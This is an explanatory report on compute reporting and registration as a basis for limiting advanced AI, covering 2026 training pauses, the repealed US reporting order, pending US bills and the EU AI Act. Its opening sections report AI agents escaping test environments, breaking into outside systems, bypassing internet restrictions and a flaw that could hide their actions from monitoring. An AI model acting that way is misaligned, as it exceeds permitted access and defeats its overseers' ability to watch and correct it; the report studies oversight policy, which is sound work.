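# Monitoring who can develop advanced AI: compute reporting and registration as a basis for international limits

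## Why a limit on AI development starts with knowing who can do it

Compute monitoring means finding out who has enough computing power to train advanced artificial intelligence, and what they are doing with it. Developers train AI models by running a very large number of arithmetic operations on AI chips, specialised processors that data centres hold by the thousand. Since 2023 several governments have tried to collect this information. Some told companies to report their largest training runs, others passed laws that put developers on a register, and researchers have drawn up plans for a worldwide list of chips. Most governments only wanted some warning of what was coming. Some advocates hope that governments will one day use the information to limit the development of advanced AI, or to agree with each other to pause it, since no government can hold a developer to a limit if it does not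 know that the developer exists.

In 2026 two of the largest developers voluntarily paused some of their training. Because no treaty was at stake, the pauses are a useful small test of whether outsiders could tell that training had paused.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went first. In July its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes the response. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models, those at or near the largest scale of the day, in any research job that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, then let jobs restart one by one. It also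 halted reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold when the paper came out.

Another stop overlapped with this one, and it covered only some of the company's model training. On 7 August the company had said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Some Astra training met those requirements and continued, as did smaller training runs and evaluations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*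 (2026), other research and work on customer products also continued.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 31 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company stopped after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly suspended its own. For several weeks it also paused "higher-risk RL environments", meaning some of the practice tasks and simulated computer systems in which a model does its reinforcement learning. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. The post also describes an earlier freeze in April, when Anthropic allowed no changes for about a month to the environments it used in production. Anthropic called that a pause too, though freezing changes to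 the training material is different from stopping the training.

The broadest stop came in September, after an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI ended the affected run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (quoted in Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Inference means running a model that already exists. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

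OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the September announcement would have believed that training was still paused. The length of the pause is also unclear. OpenAI said it lasted 11 days, a figure repeated in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and counting back from 1 October gives a start on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times report places the decision to halt development on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Both dates may be right, if OpenAI counted from the end of the one affected run. But an outsider could not tell whether the rest of OpenAI's frontier training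 had stopped for eleven days or six.

### What outsiders could confirm

Neither company said in its August post how many chips had stood idle or which data centres they were in, and neither named an outsider who had checked that the training had stopped.

Outside reviews covered other matters. Anthropic planned an independent review of the incidents with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had also run a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems at the company's invitation. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the two groups had not verified the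 fixes.

Both companies had something to gain from the announcements, though none of this is a reason to think that either lied. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that both were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock-market listings and seemed to be competing to look more careful without slowing so much that they lost customers. A competitor deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence than a blog post from a company in that position.

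People inside the industry have drawn the same conclusion. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if needed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the temporary pauses were a good first step and that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic distinguished between a company's own decisions to put safety before speed and pacing across the whole field, which requires government and industry to coordinate and "should be legible and verifiable".

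A visit to the data centres would probably not have shown an inspector which work had stopped either. In August OpenAI was still serving its customers and running smaller training jobs, and chips freed from one job can be switched to another within minutes, so the machines would likely have been busy anyway.

### What a regulator would have to know

A government that wanted to turn a voluntary pause of this kind into a rule would need to know who the developers are. OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to identify because they sell to the public and publish information about their work. A military programme, or a firm that trains a large model for its own use, has strong reasons to keep its work secret. If the pause bound only the developers that disclose their work, it would give the others an advantage.

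It would also need to know which large training runs are under way. The 2026 pauses applied to particular runs, and the same company had some jobs halted and others going in the same week. Even a good list of developers would have had the same entry for OpenAI on 19 September, 26 September and 2 October.

Limiting AI development would also require knowing who holds the chips and where. A developer that pauses keeps its machines, and OpenAI's return to training in October shows how fast it can start again. Arms-control specialists use the term "break-out time" for how long a party that abandons or cheats on a limit needs to reach the forbidden result. If a developer already has tens of thousands of chips connected in one building, obtaining hardware adds almost nothing to that time. Knowing who holds the chips also helps with the silent developers, since anyone with enough of them could train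 a large model, whether or not a regulator has heard of the firm. It helps only partly, though, because many developers rent computing power from cloud companies and would not appear on a list of chip owners.

### Why chips are the usual handle

Training also takes data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and carry them across a border on a memory stick. Skilled people are scarce, but counting them gives little indication of what they are building.

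Developing frontier AI takes so many chips that the equipment is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that most analysts use as their standard unit, draws up to 700 watts, and a standard server with eight of them weighs roughly 130 kilograms. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is therefore about 12,500 servers with a total weight of about 1,600 tonnes, and the chips alone can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A frontier developer has to buy, house and power chips in such numbers, and each of those steps leaves records with someone else.

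AI chips come from very few places. Nvidia designs most of them, and a handful of other companies, including Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, design most of the rest. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading chips designed outside China. Its most advanced production depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Three firms (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A regulator who wanted to count chips could therefore start at a few factories, as several proposals for a world register do.

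Chip production is currently concentrated in a few firms, but this has limits as a monitoring tool. Governments that can question these firms, chiefly the United States and its allies, can learn what they produce. They can see much less of production inside China, which is building its own supply chain partly because the United States has restricted what it may buy. And if governments began counting chips next year as they left the factory, they would miss the millions of AI chips already shipped.

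### The arithmetic

Chips can stand in for training because a simple multiplication connects the two. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

Training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

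The third factor is needed because no cluster runs at full speed. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, parts fail, and jobs restart. Large runs commonly reach 30 to 50 per cent of the advertised peak.

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers have commonly used for training, so a cluster of 100,000 has a peak of 10^20. At 40 per cent of peak, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in laws and proposals as a compute threshold (the level above which a legal duty applies), it must run for 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

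Smaller clusters can get there as well. They take longer in exact proportion:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years |
| 8,000 | about 1 year |
| 30,000 | about 96 days |
| 100,000 | about 29 days |

A regulator can read the table backwards. If it wants to be sure that nobody completes a 10^26 run within a year, it has to find every cluster of about 8,000 H100s or more, and it can ignore a university with a few hundred. The table also gives a sense of scale for the 2026 pauses. Eleven days on the 100,000-chip cluster of the example are worth about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold. (OpenAI has not said how much computing power its pause affected, so this is only an illustration.)

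Some of the four factors are easier to learn than others. Sales records can show the number of chips, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed. The share of peak and the running time are recorded in the developer's logs, or perhaps its cloud provider's. Without these logs, a regulator can still calculate the most computation the chips could have done in a given time. For example, 100,000 H100s running at full speed would need about 11.6 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Only someone with access to the logs could tell whether the chips reached that total or were answering customers' questions instead.

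An inspector can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who has both the chip logs and the description of the model can compare the two results, so a developer who wanted to understate a run would have to falsify both consistently.

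Two things complicate this arithmetic. The first is the number format. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format, so the same machines can perform up to twice the FLOP in a month without the model being twice as capable. The second is reinforcement learning, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing attempts, and the chips doing that work look much like chips serving customers. They also tend to run at a much lower share of their peak speed than chips in ordinary training, so a regulator who assumes 40 per cent will overestimate the operations performed. A threshold means little for such runs until its drafters decide whether the operations spent on attempts count as training.

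Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Each year, a fixed threshold therefore misses a larger share of the systems it was meant to cover, and anyone who relies on one has to plan to lower it.

### Reporting, registration, licensing, verification

Proposals for monitoring often conflate reporting, registration, licensing and verification, which differ considerably. Reporting is a duty to tell an authority about an activity or a holding, such as a training run or a cluster of chips. Registration is a duty to be on the authority's list, and to keep the entry current, in order to operate lawfully. Licensing requires the developer to get permission before it acts, and the authority can refuse. In verification, the authority or an inspector checks what a developer or a state has declared against evidence that the declaring party does not control.

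OpenAI's September pause shows how much registration, reporting, licensing and verification differ. A register would have listed OpenAI but included nothing about the pause. A reporting duty with a short deadline might have alerted an authority to the restart in the first days of October instead of on the 23rd. A licence would have required the company to ask before restarting. None of these would have shown that the training had really stopped. Confirming that would have required job logs, power readings or a record from the chips themselves, in a form that OpenAI could not edit.

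A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Completeness is harder to verify. If a developer declares one site with 100,000 H100s, and inspectors visit and count exactly that many, the declaration is correct. But the developer may have another 30,000 in a building it never mentioned. The visit would not reveal those chips, and they could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the declared site, but to test completeness they have to search for undeclared ones, with help from sales records, electricity data, satellites, informants or spies. That search never quite ends, because failing to find a second site is weak evidence that there is none.

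Any scheme for monitoring compute raises the questions of who must report, what the authority learns, who checks that information, and what could still go undetected.

### Whether monitoring must come first

The strong claim for this kind of monitoring is that it has to come before any international ban or pause on advanced AI. On this argument, a state that stops while its rival continues gives that rival an advantage, so it will stop only if it believes the rival is stopping too. It needs evidence beyond the rival's word, and evidence of a stop is hard to interpret without a baseline record of who was training what, and on which machines, beforehand. Because that record takes time to build, work on it has to begin before diplomats need it.

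Parts of this argument are open to doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic paused without proof that their competitors would, which shows that a pause can happen without monitoring, although these pauses were short and partial and the companies ended them when they chose. A rougher baseline might also be enough for states if their intelligence services can already see most large data centres. It is also unclear whether monitoring must exist before governments sign anything or only before the limit takes effect. The second claim is much easier to defend, and it would allow a treaty to set up its own register and start counting after signature. The draft treaty on superintelligence that researchers have circulated could be used to check which claim is meant.

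The rival view holds that governments should leave development alone and regulate uses and harms. On this view, the damage comes when someone uses a model to commit fraud, refuse a loan unfairly or attack a hospital's computers, and the law can forbid those things whatever the model's size. Training compute is at best a rough guide to danger, since a small specialised model may do more harm than a huge general one. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, argued along similar lines in 2024 when he vetoed a bill that applied to models above 10^26 operations. He objected that the bill was based on the cost and scale of models and took no account of whether they were deployed in high-risk settings. Another worry is that a government that knows where every large cluster is, and who rents it, gains a means of control that it may use for purposes other than safety.

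The incidents of 2026 count against the version of this view in which rules begin when a product goes on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the September model reached the internet in the middle of training, so such rules would have begun too late for either. A defender of the rival view can reply that breaking into computers is already an offence, and that a company should pay for any damage its agents do, at any stage. That is a fair reply as long as money can repair the damage. The disagreement is largely about whether AI development could cause harm too large for any court to put right afterwards. People who think it could will want to know about a training run before it ends.

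A government may want to know who can develop advanced AI even if it doesn't intend to limit development. In late September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Days earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times, he had agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on the dangers of AI. Each government can do that only to the extent that it knows what its own developers are building.

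## The US federal reporting order of 2023 and its repeal

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions on artificial intelligence. In section 4.2 he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on the training of very powerful AI models, and owners of very large computing clusters to report them. Over the next fifteen months the Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey and proposed a permanent rule, but it had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

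### What companies had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) set separate duties for developers and for owners of computers. The first applied to any company developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good, or could easily be made good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

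These companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training and how they protected it from intruders. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone with a copy run the model) and how they protected the weights. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government's standards institute wrote guidance for such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had already run that covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, or self-replication.

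The cluster duty was much shorter. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report that it existed, where it was and how much total computing power it had. They did not have to explain what the machines were doing. Still, this duty could have alerted the government to a developer that never came forward, because the owner of the machines is often a different company. (Another part of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of cloud companies.)

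### The thresholds in chips

Biden left the technical conditions to the Commerce Secretary and set interim ones. A model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. A cluster qualified if its theoretical maximum was 10^20 operations per second, its machines were in a single data centre, and the network between them ran at more than 100 gigabits per second. The network speed matters because the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly.

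The order gave no equivalent in chips, but 10^20 operations per second is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit format, or about 50,000 in 8-bit format. Since the order did not specify a number format, the owner of 60,000 H100s could not have been certain whether the reporting duty applied.

About 8,000 H100s can complete a 10^26 run within a year, so either figure is too high for a government that wants to find everyone capable of one. A developer with 30,000 H100s could have trained a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report. The developer would still have had to report the run, but if it didn't, the government would have had no report from the cluster's owner to reveal it.

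The biological threshold was far lower, at 10^23 operations. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would reach it in about 29 days. A university department could own that many, so a register of giant data centres would miss such a project.

### A defence-supply law as the legal basis

A president needs authority from a statute to impose a duty on private companies by executive order. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure supplies for national defence. The act is best known for letting the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first. It also lets the president demand information and reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

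Presidents had already delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. BIS regularly used the power to survey industries for the Defense Department, NASA and others, asking about employment, supply chains and research.

BIS explained how AI fitted into this in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It said that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models, and that more capable models would improve those products. Other countries were working to put such models into their own defences. American suppliers would therefore need models that were available, reliable and hard to hack. To tell whether suppliers would have them, the government needed to know who was developing the models, who had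 the hardware to do so, and what the companies' tests had found. It also had to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

This is a reasonable case for a survey but an awkward basis for limits on AI. BIS wrote that the information would help the government decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of these models. The act is meant to ensure that the country has enough of what its defence requires. A president who wanted the same reports to slow development would need a quite different justification or a new law from Congress.

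### The proposed quarterly rule

The proposed rule would have required any American person or organisation that planned to cross a threshold within the next six months to notify BIS by email. Notifications would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects in the order, plus anything else relevant to the safety of the models or to national security, and the company would have had 30 days to reply. It would have had 14 days to correct a filing that BIS found incomplete and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

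BIS also suggested changes to the interim thresholds:

| | Order of 2023 | Rule proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | same threshold, in a separate survey |
| Peak speed of cluster | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
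| Network speed | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of cluster | a single data centre | no condition |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications, and manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed that assumes it is in use. BIS ruled out that figure, though it still did not specify a number format. The higher network speed would have excluded some older clusters, because servers with H100s typically have 400-gigabit connections, while those of the previous generation have 200. Dropping the single-building condition was probably the most important change. Under the order, an owner could have stayed below the threshold by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring data centres joined by a fast link.

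BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. This definition would have covered much of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused. However, BIS did not say whether the computing operations used to generate the model's attempts during training counted.

The six-month look-ahead was useful because a 29-day run could easily have begun and ended between two reporting dates. It would have been less useful for following a pause. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 fell entirely between the July and October dates, and the rule did not require a report when a run stopped.

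The rule also had no procedure for verifying companies' answers. BIS would have checked their submissions for gaps, but it did not propose to visit data centres or read job logs, even though the Defense Production Act allows inspections. A company that wilfully failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risked up to a year in prison. The fine would not have deterred a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, though the prison term might have deterred its executives.

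### What the government collected before the repeal

BIS collected some information through a mandatory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Because BIS chose the recipients, the survey could not uncover a developer unknown to BIS unless another company mentioned it. By BIS's description, the survey also did not go to companies that only owned large clusters. The proposed rule would have corrected both problems by requiring companies to identify themselves.

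The answers are not public, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish them unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. BIS estimated in the proposed rule that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, which gives a rough idea of how many were involved. It also noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", so the survey must have been mostly about plans and smaller models. Foreign governments could not see the answers, so they could not have used them as a baseline for an agreement.

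Public comment on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks later, and BIS had not issued a final rule when he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that he rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. This did not change the Defense Production Act, whose survey powers Congress must renew periodically. But the proposed rule cited Biden's order as part of its authority, so BIS would have needed at least a new justification to finish it.

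### Objections to compulsory reports

The main legal objection was that Biden had stretched a law meant for wars and shortages. No AI company was refusing to supply the armed forces, and whether a model can copy itself has little to do with industrial capacity. A duty to report every quarter, with no end date, also looks more like regulation than a study of an industry. Defenders could answer that Congress did not limit the survey power to emergencies, and that BIS had used it on other industries in peacetime. That answer seems good for questions about who has clusters and how large they are, but weaker for open-ended questions about safety. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so BIS would have had to persuade a court that its reading was correct. The repeal came before any court had ruled on the objection.

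Another objection rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as forbid it. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional because they made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. But those reports were public and required companies to take positions on contested subjects. The location of a data centre is a plain fact, and BIS would have received it in confidence. Test results are a harder case because a company has to decide what counts as a dangerous capability before it can report one.

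BIS estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. If fifteen companies shared that equally, each would need about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is trivial for a developer that can afford 100,000 H100s. As computing became cheaper, more organisations could have had to report, particularly since the definition of "company" included universities and research centres, but BIS could have raised the thresholds to prevent that. Another complaint was that computing power may be the wrong thing to measure. Omaar (2024) objected to the thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

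Protecting trade secrets is the most serious practical problem. A file that lists the largest clusters, the next six months of training plans and the measures protecting each model's weights would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS promised confidentiality, called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would verify how companies use their chips, why anyone should trust the verifiers, and how they would keep the information safe. Their main answer is to collect very little. Verifiers might learn whether a training run passes a threshold, for example, but not what data the model learns from. They add that the largest American developers had already shown some willingness to cooperate, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called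 in Senate testimony for an international agency to verify computing power.

Section 4.2 went well beyond that minimum. A narrower duty to report only who is training, where, on how many chips and from what date would expose less if the reports leaked and would be easier to defend against both legal objections.

Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI Commission also objected, arguing that the order's provisions helped reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. A country that suspects this is unlikely to let the United States run an international register.

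### What the government could learn in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no general federal duty to report large training runs or computing clusters. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, instead sets up a voluntary system in which developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government decides which models qualify by testing their cyber capabilities, not by counting the operations used to train them. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Even if they all took part, the government would see a model only when it was nearly ready for release, and a model that a developer kept for its own use would not trigger a review.

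The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, adds nothing to this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The team and the auditor report to the committee. The accord does not require companies to send those reports to the government, and it sets up no government-appointed auditor. None of the four layers covers how many chips a company has. The government may learn a little more from the "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group will consult AI companies and report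 on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

Of the several bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a federal register of frontier AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. "Large" frontier developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would keep a public list. They would also have to report serious safety incidents and any catastrophic risk from their models, including models they use only internally.

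The bill has stronger checks than Biden's order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would undergo an independent audit every year. The largest would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development. Fines for breaking the reporting rules would run to $1 million per violation per day.

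The register would, however, be an incomplete list of who can develop advanced AI. To count as large, a developer must have had revenues above $50 million over the past three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so a laboratory with billions from investors but almost no sales would not have to register. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no duty to give notice of a training run or to report a cluster, so the Commerce Secretary would have the power to halt a run but no routine way of knowing it was under way. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also allows the Under Secretary to raise the computing threshold but not to lower it, although more efficient training would require lowering it. The bill does count the operations used in later reinforcement learning, whereas Biden's order left unclear whether they counted.

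Other proposals would do less to identify developers, or would identify them through licensing. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress under which developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has outlined a system of federal charters in which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate. Her framework does not define "AI company", and she has not yet introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

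The most restrictive bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. The pause would therefore begin before the regulator could list the developers covered by it. Another agency would have to identify them, and no agency has had a general duty to keep such a list since January 2025.

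None of these proposals had become law by early December. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to cover AI systems that help build their successors. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). She would probably still need Republican support, because the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who prefers companies to police themselves, can veto any bill that passes.

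## The European Union's duty to notify large models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of their largest AI models. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break it. The duty resembles the one Biden's order placed on developers, but its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Unlike the order, the Act does not require companies to report large computing clusters.

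### Which models the law covers

The duty applies to any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not qualify. The Commission's draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples were academic research projects, which it thought should fall outside the law.

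Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

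100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days, and 800 can do it within a year. The duty therefore covers developers with much less hardware than the American one did. It also covers developers outside Europe, because it applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, including through a website or a free download. Companies with models in the class must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

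### Two weeks to notify

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips to a large training run well in advance, so they usually know beforehand whether the model will meet the threshold. Under the guidelines, they should estimate the total compute before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Those who expect to stay below the threshold must keep tracking their compute, because later stages of training count towards the same total.

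The notice can still arrive after training has begun. A developer that made its estimate the day before starting a run on 100,000 H100s could train for 13 days, and reach about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, before the notice was due. The Act does not require the developer to wait for an answer.

The notification is short. The Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. Other duties in the Act cover much of the rest of what Biden's order asked for.

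### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The best argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission will not accept that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because somebody still has to maintain those safeguards. The developer's obligations continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

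Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would help other governments, which could not see the answers to the American survey. However, it would not exactly match the set of models above 10^25 FLOP, because it would include any smaller models the Commission had designated as posing systemic risk and omit any larger ones whose developers had successfully contested that classification.

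### Estimating training compute

Developers may use any method to estimate training compute that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. The guidelines describe two methods, both of which an inspector could also use. The hardware method calculates compute from the chips and their running time, and the architecture method calculates it from the model's parameters and training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, makes a good example because Meta published the figures for both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

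6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Austria's regulator reached the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press. For the hardware method, Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 time, or 1.11 × 10^11 seconds. With a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and again assuming 40 per cent of it:

(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

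The second result is about 16 per cent higher, which is within the permitted error, and the two would agree at 35 per cent of peak. Both results put the model well above the threshold. The permitted error matters more for a model close to the threshold, because a developer that estimates 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

The guidelines also set out what to include:

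| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-team tests |
| Generating training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate |
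| | Training a separate model that scores the main model's attempts |
| | Failed experiments whose results the developer discards |

These rules settle two questions that the American rules left open. Operations count equally in every number format, whether 8-bit or 16-bit. The guidelines do not mention the attempts that a model produces during reinforcement learning, but they appear to cover them, because they count private training data, including rejected samples, and generally anything that contributes to the model's capabilities.

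### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies take a model that another developer has released and train it further. The Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model if its further training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission itself.

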